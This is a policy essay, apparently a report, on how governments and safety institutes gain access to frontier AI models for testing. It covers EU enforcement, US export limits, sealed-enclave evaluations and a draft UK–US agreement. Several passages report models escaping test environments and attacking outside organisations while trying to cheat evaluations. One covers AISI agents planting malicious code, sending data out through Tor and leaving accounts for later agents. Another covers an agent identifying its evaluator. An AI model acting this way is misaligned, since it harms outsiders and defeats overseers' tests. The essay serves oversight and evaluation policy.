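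Staffing also limits what the AI Office can inspect. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By comparison, the American audit inspectors sent more than 30 people to Hong Kong to examine eight audits. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and can bring in outside experts, but it could probably not run deep evaluations of several models at once.

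### The agents that broke into other organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan reports that the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and were trying to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

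The Commission was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, according to a Reuters report in ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, says the office had sent both companies requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough.

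The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could begin that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

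### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Both happened during the developers' own tests, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". A developer can therefore argue that the Commission has no authority over a model until the company offers it in Europe.

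The Act separately exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, according to the text on ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. This exemption would be harder to use here because OpenAI and Anthropic develop their models mainly to sell them.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act offers some support for this view. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use, which would make little sense if their duties began only on release. The exclusion for research also ends once a model is on the market. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, and the Commission would have a better case if OpenAI was already offering that model in Europe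 when it escaped.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system that the developer sells or puts into service. The exception for some purely internal uses does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a company that used a frontier model only for its own work might come under the Act. But this explanation relies on a recital, an introductory passage that helps to interpret a law without creating duties. The Act also defines putting a system into service in terms of use in the EU, so a test on American servers could still fall outside the Act.

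The dispute also affects testing before release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and the July regulation lets it keep one off the market in an emergency. But that regulation cannot extend the Act, and a developer could argue that a model still in development is outside the definition. If the Commission ordered access to an American model due out in a month, the company might go to court, and the model could be in public use before the judges ruled.

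### No sign yet of an Article 92 order

Virkkunen said before August that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary". The Commission appears not to have required access so far. Its spokesperson said in December that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic, and no published account describes an Article 92 order to any other developer. The Commission can issue such an order without first opening formal proceedings, so the delay in opening them would not explain the lack of an order.

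The EU's contacts over Anthropic's Mythos models were voluntary. Before the June directive, the company made its offer to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, according to Agence Europe. Virkkunen responded to the directive by calling Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Published accounts do not show that ENISA or the AI Office has tested any Mythos model, before the directive or since its withdrawal.

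In July, the European Commission (2026) announced that it would work with ENISA on a plan to give European organisations structured access to advanced models for cyber security. ENISA and the Commission's research centre would also build a secure platform for testing AI. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, observes that the EU still relied on negotiated access to American models. Less than a month later, the Commission would be able to demand access under Article 92, but that article serves evaluation and would not give European hospitals a model to use for their own defence.

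### Hungary's proposal for teams inside developers

Martino Lena reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies. Permanent teams would have some advantages over occasional inspections. They could follow a model through training, talk to the engineers, and notice when a company changed a test after a bad result. They would also need less time to learn how the company's systems work, which matters when a release is only weeks away.

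Martino Lena thinks access is necessary but warns that it would not by itself reveal the judgments behind a company's safety claims. For example, when OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted the model's refusals as successes, assuming that the model was able to help but unwilling. This is a cautious choice that reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability, but an outsider could mistake it for a purely technical step. She wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where developers make such choices and to require companies to explain theirs. An official inside the company could ask about these choices as they arose, but after a year of working there might also come to share the company's assumptions.

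The proposal would also face legal and sovereignty obstacles in the United States. Article 92 does not mention stationing officials abroad, and the US government would probably object if European regulators exercised official powers in San Francisco without its consent. A directive like the one in June would bar most team members from using the model.

### When Brussels orders what Washington forbids

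Suppose the Commission orders an American developer to let AI Office staff examine a model's weights within 30 days, but the US Commerce Department has told the company that it needs a licence to give any foreign person access to the weights. No such case has arisen, so what follows is an inference from the two sets of rules.

The company's safest first step would be to apply for the licence and ask the Commission for more time. The July regulation allows an extension if the company gives its reasons before the deadline, although the Commission must consider whether the delay would harm its investigation. This solves the problem if the department grants the licence, but if the department refuses or doesn't answer, the company has only gained a few weeks.

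The company could also offer something less sensitive, such as documents or black-box access through an API. Remote use may not legally be an export, but a letter as broad as the one in June would cover it at least until a court ruled otherwise. The Commission could accept if its evaluation did not need the weights. Otherwise, the regulation would bar the company from imposing limits that seriously impeded the work.

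The Commission could also have the test done by independent experts who are American citizens working in the United States, and so are not foreign persons. But American officials might treat access for the Commission's agents as access for the Commission, and the experts might need a licence to send detailed findings to Brussels. The company would therefore want the department's agreement before it gave the experts access.

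The developer could reduce its future exposure by withdrawing the model from Europe. But the Act does not clearly state that withdrawal cancels an existing order, and the Commission has five years to impose a fine for past conduct.

The Commission's leverage would also depend on how broad the American ban was. In June, Anthropic had to turn off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every European customer, so a threat to remove them from the European market would have been pointless. The company would be in a worse position if Washington let Europeans use a model but forbade the company to show its weights to foreign officials, because it would then have European sales to lose.

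If every compromise failed, the company would have to break one of the two laws. It would probably obey the American one, because breaking export rules can lead to criminal charges and the US government also controls the company's other exports. The Commission might then collect a large fine and still learn nothing about the model.

The company could ask the Court of Justice to cancel the fine. The Act penalizes intentional or negligent failures, and a company that refuses access in order to obey American law has still refused intentionally. But fines must be proportionate, so the judges might well reduce the fine if the company had applied for a licence and offered other ways to test the model.

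Even if the Commission won outright in the EU courts, the AI Office would not gain access, because European judges cannot issue an American export licence. An American court could strike down the licence requirement if the department had exceeded its powers, but it could not cancel the Commission's order. Articles 91 to 93 make no exception for foreign export controls, and a Commission order does not entitle a company to an American licence.

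Congress dealt with a similar conflict, over emails Microsoft stored in Ireland, partly by authorizing agreements in which each country lifts its own prohibitions. The United States and the EU have no such agreement for AI models. Without one, the Commission does not have to consult Washington before ordering access to a model, and the Commerce Department does not have to consult Brussels before forbidding that access.

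## Testing a model without handing over its weights

The Commission and the Commerce Department would have less to disagree about if European officials could test an American model without getting anything they could take away. Testers have four practical options. They can query the model through a monitored interface, visit the developer's premises, or use a secure government-run facility. The fourth and newest option is a sealed computing environment, in which hardware hides the model from the tester and the test questions from the developer.

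| Arrangement | Where the weights sit | What the tester can learn | Who can see the questions | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored interface | Developer's servers | Answers, plus any internal data the developer exposes | Tester and developer | Questions, login details, answers that help someone copy the model |
| Developer's premises | Developer's servers | Potentially everything, under supervision | Tester and usually the developer | Questions, and whatever testers remember or carry out |
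| Government facility | A copy on the government's computers | Potentially everything | Tester and the host government | The weights |
| Sealed environment | An encrypted copy that lasts as long as the test | Only the results both sides agreed to release | Tester | Anything the approved code lets out, or a flaw in the hardware exposes |

### Interfaces, visits and government facilities

Testing through an interface is usually quickest, because the developer already runs one for its customers. But the developer can read every question. It can promise not to keep records, but the institute has to trust that promise, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that questions could still end up in a later model's training data by accident. The paper cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of the 31 models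 examined.

A model that has been trained on a test's questions gets a misleading score. It may look more dangerous than it is if the test covers biology, or safer than it is if the test covers safeguards, because it has learned to refuse the requests in the test but not similar ones. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods of outside testing do too little to protect secrets, particularly the evaluator's.

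An interface also leaves the tester unsure which model is answering. A developer could release a different version from the one it offered for testing, deliberately or by mistake. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) suggests it may become possible to detect significant changes to the weights through an interface, but calls for more rigorous research into the limits of such techniques.

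Testers who visit the developer can examine the model much more closely, since they can use the developer's internal tools to inspect activations or alter a copy of the model while staff watch. The developer can control what visitors take out, much as the Chinese authorities did when American inspectors read audit papers. The testers' questions are harder to protect, because they run on the developer's machines. Trask and colleagues also observe that direct access to frontier weights tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees, who are less independent. An export control like the June 2026 directive could also rule out visits by foreign testers.

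In a government facility, the institute controls the computers, so it can keep its questions from the developer and use classified knowledge about weapons. But the weights have to be brought into the facility. If CAISI hosted the test, the weights could stay in the United States, though AISI would have to trust CAISI with its questions. If AISI hosted it, a copy would cross the Atlantic, and the weights could then be stolen from a second place. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no outside evaluator has received an unprotected copy of frontier weights just to keep its questions secret.

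A British facility would have to be at least as secure as the developer's own. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, provides the usual scale, with five security levels defined by the attackers each should stop. Level one should stop amateurs, level three criminal gangs and insiders, and level five the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. If a developer had reached level four and AISI only level three, a foreign intelligence service would probably try to steal the weights from AISI first.

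### How a sealed environment works

A sealed environment, or secure enclave, runs on a processor that its manufacturer has modified. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign statements about the software it is running. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

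The chip also has to keep out the computer's owner. Each time an enclave starts, the chip makes a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. Data centre staff who took out the memory would find only encrypted data.

Encryption doesn't protect the data if the program inside the enclave sends it somewhere else, so both sides need proof of exactly which code is running, called attestation. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the test program, the layer below it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes. The chip signs the list of hashes along with a number the person checking has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old list as a new one.

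The developer and the institute each compare the list with the hashes they expect. They can compute the expected hashes by building the software from its published source code, or have an auditor they trust do it. Neither sends anything into the enclave until every hash matches.

Trask and colleagues illustrate the final step, releasing only the agreed results, with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short program that compares two numbers, reports who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check that the enclave is running that program, then send their balances.

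An AI evaluation is harder, because the code may be as secret as the data. The developer may not want to show AISI how it runs its model, and AISI may not want to show how it marks the answers. Each side can therefore hide part of its code, as long as a program checks that the hidden part calls only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, manages the process. The two sides can exchange dummy versions of the model and the test, so each can write code that works with the other's. They then upload the real ones. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs it and sends the results to the recipients they named in advance.

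Both sides still have to trust the cloud company and the chip manufacturer, which could break the seal if they worked together. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) notes that an outsider might also find a flaw in the hardware, as has happened with earlier enclaves. The chip's lowest layers of software are closed, so outsiders cannot rebuild and check them. The trials so far have used chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which are all American. Britain may not mind, but an institute in a country that trusts Washington less might worry about what the American government could make these companies do.

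### From five rows of data to Gemini

In 2024, OpenMined tried the method with staff from AISI and Anthropic. They tested GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, on five rows of a public biology dataset. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and the public dataset stood in for AISI's secret data. With everyone on one call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

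The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a test and run it this way, but neither had a real secret to protect. The researcher could also see the model's full design, which a developer would want to hide. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still thought such techniques had to become significantly more efficient before they could work for frontier models.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a more serious trial on 27 August. Two outside organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used questions from the reserve of a benchmark by the consortium MLCommons. The questions covered weapons, cyber attacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had ever processed them.

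Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. Neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The Singaporean test is a close precedent for what AISI would want, because a foreign government's institute tested an American company's proprietary model without either side having to reveal its secrets.

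Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge that the seal was weaker in practice than in the design. AVERI accepted the set-up even though it could not inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting that code to use only open-source functions would have taken too much work. Outsiders could not exactly reproduce the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

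Google therefore owned the model, the data centre and the service that verified the seal. Because Google also built the model under test, the usual assurance that a cloud company has little reason to spy on its customers is less convincing. A government institute could reasonably ask for the test to run on another company's cloud; the 2024 pilot used Microsoft's.

The model was also small enough to run on one Nvidia H100 processor. The largest models need many processors, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of the traffic between them could reveal something about a model's design. The participants wrote the 2026 technical report themselves. It gives no scores, so the trial provides evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety.

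Computing speed is no longer the main obstacle. The encryption slows the processor by less than 5 per cent, and Trask, Messing and colleagues found that the bottleneck was legal agreements and code review. Lawyers could settle most of the terms in advance and reuse them, which should help when a model is due out in a month. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data, and plans to use the lessons in voluntary standards. American officials might find it easier to approve a foreign test that followed those standards.

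Developers also lose the ability to spot a tester collecting answers to train a copy of the model. They would have to insist that the approved code either limit how many answers leave the enclave or release only scores.

### RUSI's ratings of access and risk

RAND's security levels rate a site by which thieves it can keep out. Hurel and colleagues instead consider the risks when a developer deliberately gives outsiders access. They cite RAND's report on ways to steal weights, so their framework supplements the levels. RUSI published the framework in May 2026, after three workshops and interviews that involved 39 experts, some from frontier developers. Google supported the project.

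The framework takes its three tiers from Charnock and colleagues and labels them AL1 (black-box), AL2 (grey-box) and AL3 (white-box). It then divides access into more specific types and rates how much each would help an attacker. A high rating means that the attack would be much harder without that access. A medium rating means that the access helps but is not the main route, and a low one that it helps only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

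| What the tester gets | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every type of access carries some risk and that the power to change a model's internals carries the most. Fine-tuning counts as grey-box access but belongs in the riskiest category because it changes the model, so risk doesn't simply increase from black-box to white-box access. Fine-tuning is also one of the best ways to find out whether a model has a hidden ability. The framework recommends doing this in an isolated environment. If the developer also deletes the altered copy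 afterwards, the changes should never reach the public.

Stolen login details, and accounts that stay open after a test ends, make all the other risks worse. The remedies are common in ordinary computer security and include hardware keys, access that expires automatically, and a check of the evaluator's own security before testing starts. The framework makes developers responsible for the technical measures and has them share responsibility with evaluators for nearly all the procedures and contract terms.

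For the longer term, Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers, evaluators and governments agree on common terms for access and match the level of access to the purpose of each test. They also want shared standards for granting, monitoring and revoking access, and a system for reporting incidents so that experts can revise the ratings. Incident reports are needed because the ratings rest largely on expert judgement and many of the paper's examples are unrelated to outside testing.

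The framework also focuses on harm people cause through malice or carelessness. It mostly leaves out models that misbehave on their own, and AISI had to deal with such a case two months later.

### The cyber test that reached real people

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The data came from the agent that was trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had started on 25 July.

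The institute had been using seven models to compare two simulated networks. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of these actions were part of the attack on the project. One agent also left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used.

The agents reached the internet through open access that AISI had given them for downloading tools, not by breaking out of its isolated test environment. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the rules, but agents with correct instructions misbehaved too.

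AISI admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning, since it posted on its blog on 21 July about finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Leaving the weights with the developer would not have prevented the incident. An agent acts through its tools, and AISI had connected those tools to the internet. Even if every measure against theft had worked, a stranger would still have received the agent's messages.

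AISI stopped all related tests and cut its staff's access to the most capable models. It notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted others who were affected. It also planned an outside review by METR and began checking past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

The restart in October came with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Under commitments in the August report, staff would also justify internet access for each test and check that every task had a legitimate solution. AISI's 1 October update also covered remaining work.

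Evaluators can also reveal confidential information to the model they are testing. In April, AISI described an experiment in which an agent in an isolated environment worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its operators and part of its research timeline, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. A model that can identify its evaluator may behave better during testing than it would elsewhere, which would make the results less useful.

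AISI has since used simulations to study attacks like the one in July without involving the public. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did. However, a model that recognises a simulation may act differently on the real internet.

### Which tests still need the weights

AISI could run most of its published tests of American models while the weights stay with the developer. Sets of questions, simulated cyber attacks and attempts to break safeguards need only a connection to a running model, sometimes with its filters off. A sealed environment can also hide AISI's questions from the developer, though so far only for a fairly small model.

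A sealed environment has to block outgoing traffic, so AISI would have to simulate the internet inside it to test a cyber agent that normally uses the live internet. Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that an enclave could also halt a model that tampered with its own test environment, because the hashes would no longer match. But the method they describe computes the hashes as the software loads, so someone would have to repeat the check during the test.

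Fine-tuning and tests that use word probabilities require more help from the developer, but the institute doesn't need its own copy of the model. The developer can fine-tune a temporary copy on the institute's data and let the institute query it. The developer would see the data, so the institute might not want to use its most sensitive material.

Reading or altering a model's activations requires working directly with the weights. AISI could still run its code where they are held, either at the developer's offices or eventually in an enclave. The software to hide the model's design from testers during this work is still in development. Testers also choose each experiment based on earlier results, so a week would allow few experiments if both sides had to approve every new piece of code, as they did in the 2024 pilot. For now, a supervised visit would probably work better.

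An institute has the best case for keeping a full copy of a model in a government facility when it must be able to repeat a result without relying on the developer's machines, or when a test uses weapons knowledge that officials will not put on anyone else's computer, even a sealed one. CAISI could host such a test of an American model if the British testers had any security clearances and export licence they needed.

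## What an agreement on model access would have to say

A supervised visit or a sealed computer can protect a model's weights, but AISI still needs permission to use either. The table compares how existing arrangements and the 2026 restrictions deal with access.

| Arrangement | Who asks whom | What for | Who checks | Grounds for refusal | Limits on use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British–American MLAT | One central authority asks the other | Existing records, testimony, objects | Justice Department, and a court if it must compel a company | Essential interests, political offences and others | Mainly criminal cases; other uses need consent | About ten months on average (2013 estimate) |
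| CLOUD Act agreement | Police or intelligence agency asks a foreign company | Customers' communications and records | A court or other independent authority in the requesting state | Order falls outside the agreement | Consent for third countries and some trials | Usually much faster than an MLAT |
| Second Protocol, Article 7 (not yet in force) | Authority asks a foreign provider | Subscriber information | Provider's government, if it asks for copies | Same as for mutual assistance, or to protect an investigation | Data protection rules | 30 days, then through the government |
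| IOSCO memorandum | One regulator asks another | Financial records, statements | Regulator that receives the request | National interest, domestic law and others | Stated purpose and related enforcement | No set deadline |
| US–China audit protocol | American inspectors choose Chinese audit firms | Complete audit papers, interviews | Chinese authorities assist and transfer documents | None published | Some data "view only" | Nine weeks for the first inspections |
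| Voluntary testing | Institute asks a developer | Mostly black-box access | Developer | None needed | Contract | Varies; one week for some outside testers |
| American limits of 2026 | US government orders or asks developers | Withholding models from foreigners | Commerce Department in June, White House in September | Licence application in June, no procedure in September | Not applicable | 18 days in June, at least 17 from September |
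| EU AI Act | Commission orders a developer | Information, or access up to the weights | AI Board gives advice; courts can review fines | None listed | Confidentiality and deletion | Set in each order |

None of these arrangements gives a foreign institute a right, agreed to by the developer's state, to test a running model within a month. The Commission has a right to test, but the developer's state has not agreed to it. AISI has usually had that state's agreement but no right to test.

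The draft agreement below, between Britain and the United States, combines parts of these arrangements. No government has proposed it. The choice of parts is an inference from how each one has worked, and the time limits are only suggestions.

### Who may test, why and how

The United States would approve AISI in advance, as it approves partner countries under the CLOUD Act, and Britain would do the same for CAISI. A joint team would check each institute's computer security, staff vetting and ability to contain an AI agent, much as a team of regulators checks applicants to the IOSCO memorandum. The criteria should be public. President Trump's June order leaves the choice of "trusted partners" to officials and developers, and the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal to publish criteria for that choice. Approval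 would also serve as a standing export authorization, so a developer would not need a new licence for every test.

AISI could test for dangerous capabilities, unsafe behaviour and weak safeguards. Like the American inspectors in Hong Kong, it would choose what to examine and would not have to suspect anyone of an offence. It could not use a test to help a British competitor, prepare a prosecution or gather intelligence. In each request, AISI would name the model, the tests, the staff and the dates. It would ask for no more access than the tests need, a rule that Hurel and colleagues recommend for private evaluators.

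An annex, which the two institutes could amend themselves, would set a minimum level of access for each kind of test. Any approved institute could get black-box access, with the filters off where necessary. Fine-tuning and work on a model's internals would require a second approval, just as IOSCO's enhanced memorandum gives further powers to regulators that are ready for them. The weights would stay in the United States. For the most sensitive tests, AISI and CAISI could form a joint team like those the Second Protocol provides for.

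Developers would join voluntarily, but one that joined would have to provide at least the minimum access. Britain would need a statute to make them join.

### Review and refusal

AISI would send its request to the developer and a copy to CAISI, following the notice procedure in the Second Protocol. CAISI would have five working days to object, or ten if AISI wanted to fine-tune the model or study its internals. If CAISI did not reply, the test could go ahead. CLOUD Act agreements similarly take effect unless Congress blocks them within 180 days. For a model due out in a month, a five-day review would leave AISI about three weeks for a black-box test.

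RUSI observes that the June order reinforces a state's claim to assess a model before anyone else. Under the draft, American officials could start first, but their own unfinished tests would not be a valid reason to keep AISI waiting past the deadline.

CAISI could object if a request fell outside the agreement, if AISI had left a security weakness unrepaired, or if a tester had failed vetting. The United States would probably also insist on the MLAT's broad right to refuse requests that would harm its essential interests. To limit the use of that right, a senior official would have to consult Britain about whether conditions could solve the problem, then sign any refusal and give written reasons. The refusal would lapse after 15 working days unless the official renewed it. The developer could also object to a test that would expose its secrets, and the two institutes would have to answer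 the objection before the test began.

The agreement would bar both governments from avoiding this procedure by privately asking a developer to withhold a model or provide deeper access. If one tried, the developer would be free to tell the other. Britain's secret order to Apple shows why developers need that freedom.

### Use, security and renewal

AISI could use its findings to advise the British government. It could publish them after the model's release, once the developer had a chance to point out any secrets. It would need consent from CAISI and the developer before giving the findings to an intelligence agency or a third country. As under the IOSCO memorandum, it would have to warn the other side before obeying a legal demand for the material.

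These limits would affect AISI's other partnerships. Britain and Australia have signed a memorandum on cooperation between AISI and the new Australian institute, which aims at sharing information on AI capabilities and risks, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). AISI would have to keep unreleased American results out of those exchanges until it had consent. Five working days without a reply would count as consent, to prevent the slow approvals that the Justice Department has complained of under the CLOUD Act agreement. AISI could send an urgent warning without consent if it described the danger but not the method.

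For security, the draft takes several contract terms from Hurel and colleagues. AISI would have to destroy confidential data after a test and could not log answers for use in distillation. It would also have to tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a set number of hours. In return, the developer would agree not to sue testers who acted in good faith.

Both institutes and every participating developer would keep a contact point open day and night, as the parties to the Budapest Convention do. They would report a leak, an escaped agent or harm to an outsider within 24 hours. The developer would preserve the exact version of the model involved and its logs. AISI would also have to monitor any cyber test with internet access while it ran.

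Either government could suspend testing after a serious breach by the other side's institute. The rules would follow the Second Protocol's data protection article. The suspending government would need evidence of the breach, and would have to give ten working days' notice and hold talks first. It would have to resume testing once the institute had fixed the problem. In an emergency, it could suspend testing immediately but would have to explain why within two days.

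The agreement would last two years, compared with five under the CLOUD Act, because testing methods and models change faster than legal systems. Before each renewal, the institutes would publish the number of requests, refusals and late replies, and the number of flaws that developers had fixed as a result. A government that wanted to leave earlier would have to give six months' notice.

### The draft in four situations

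The White House's September 2026 request to withhold new models from AISI is the easiest case for the draft. Officials wanted to secure American systems first, and the draft could have given them five working days to do so. To delay longer, they would have had to give Britain their reasons in writing, so AISI would not have had to rely on a newspaper report. But an official could still have claimed essential interests and renewed the refusal, and no court would have overruled it. The draft also would not have applied to Mythos 5.1 if Anthropic had stayed outside the scheme.

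The June directive is a harder case, because the Commerce Department acted under export control law and believed it faced an emergency. If the department had promised AISI access only in a memorandum, the directive would have overridden the promise. A standing authorization in the export regulations would have been stronger, unless the directive expressly revoked it. The department could reasonably have kept that authorization, since it later exempted more than 100 named American organisations. AISI would still have needed its own connection to the models, because Anthropic turned off the ordinary service for everyone.

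A British–American agreement would not cover an EU evaluation order. The United States and the EU could sign a similar agreement, in which the Commerce Department promised to decide on a licence within ten working days and the Commission promised not to fine the developer in the meantime. They could also agree to try less sensitive access first. The clause on permitted purposes would be harder to settle, because the AI Office tests models partly to find out whether a company has broken the law. If the Commission could use the results to impose a fine, American officials would be helping to build a case against an American company. Barring that use would remove much of the Commission's reason to order the test.

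Under the draft, AISI could not get a copy of the weights. It could instead ask for a supervised visit, a joint test hosted by CAISI or, once the technology can handle the largest models, a sealed environment. If it only wanted to repeat an earlier result, it could use the preserved version on the developer's computers. None of these options would work for a test based on secret weapons knowledge that Britain would not put on an American computer. The two governments would have to negotiate that case separately, and they might well decide to do without the test.

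### Chavez's rules for the kill switch and the long arm

The closest published proposal concerns customers who use American AI, though it also responds to the June directive. In *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, Chavez (2026) argues that no American company can guarantee foreign customers that their services will stay on or that the US government will never see their data. Only the government can limit its power to cut off a service through sanctions or export controls (the "kill switch") and its power to use the CLOUD Act or foreign intelligence law to obtain data that American providers hold abroad (the "long arm").

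Chavez would let the United States cut off an ally only for specific reasons, such as sanctions evasion, diversion of technology to banned users, a serious security breach or the theft of model weights. Officials would normally have to name their legal authority and give the ally notice and a chance to fix the problem. They would try lesser steps first, such as slowing the service. AI systems that support essential services such as health care would keep running even during a full cut-off. A restriction on a whole model would have to take the narrowest form that met the concern. These protections would cover only allies and trusted partners that kept their own security commitments.

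When American investigators seek data that a cloud provider holds for a foreign government body or operator of critical services, Chavez wants them to approach that customer directly, or go through its government, before they turn to the provider. The customer would get notice and a chance to object. These rules would start from the CLOUD Act agreements with Britain and Australia but go further for public bodies. Foreign intelligence surveillance cannot work with such notice, so Chavez would write its existing safeguards into a statute instead.

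The draft includes the notice, reasons and separate emergency procedure that Chavez prefers. Its list of grounds for refusal is weaker because it includes essential interests. Including them may be unavoidable for unreleased models, whose dangers officials do not yet know, but Chavez's requirement to choose the narrowest restriction would be a useful addition. Under that requirement, the Commerce Department would have had to explain in June why British government testers posed the same risk as an anonymous foreign user.

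Chavez's proposals would not give AISI access to an unreleased model, because they protect services that customers already have. They would help hospitals that depend on a model, a case the draft does not cover. The rule on data could also protect AISI if it kept its secret test questions with an American cloud company, because investigators would normally have to ask AISI for them before asking the company.

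Chavez would start with government-backed deals under the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American technology abroad, and put the terms into law once they had worked in practice. He has held senior policy posts at Google and Microsoft, and American cloud companies would benefit if foreign governments trusted them more. But he is right about the imbalance between permanent powers and temporary promises. Existing rules let officials revoke an export licence "in whole or in part, without notice", so even the draft's standing authorization would need further protection.

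### Recognising each other's tests

Mutual recognition would let one institute accept another's results without repeating the test. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, warns that without common standards, companies could face a patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes. The Cabinet Office says Britain and Canada will develop interoperable standards to enable recognition of AI security practices, which falls some way short of recognising each other's results. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) calls for interoperable standards and shared public institutions across the United States and its allies.

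Others have proposed stronger institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to harmonise and monitor national rules. Under this proposal, countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would give an international network of safety institutes authority to pause development of a model whose risks they judged unacceptable. The United States is unlikely to accept that soon, given that it objected even to British testing in 2026.

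The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose leading contributors come from Chinese institutions and the University of Cambridge, recommends a slower approach. Countries would first exchange methods and test together, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results".

That order makes sense because the methods are still immature. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the prompts can significantly alter a model's score. When the British and American institutes tested the same Claude model in 2024, they got conflicting results on hacking. An institute could still accept that a specific version of a model got a certain score under a published method, but it should remain free to repeat part of the test and draw its own conclusion about the danger.

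Recognition could also leave weaker institutes dependent on stronger ones. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that in the international network's three published joint exercises, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. They are credited as co-authors, but there is no record of Kenya running a model.

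Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that researchers who designed a test but did not control its computers, funding or model access were at most partly independent. AISI is far better funded than its Kenyan counterpart, but under the draft it too would rely on the developer's computers. Its rights to choose models, repeat tests and publish results would partly make up for this reliance, though a developer could still cut off its access.

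### Objections

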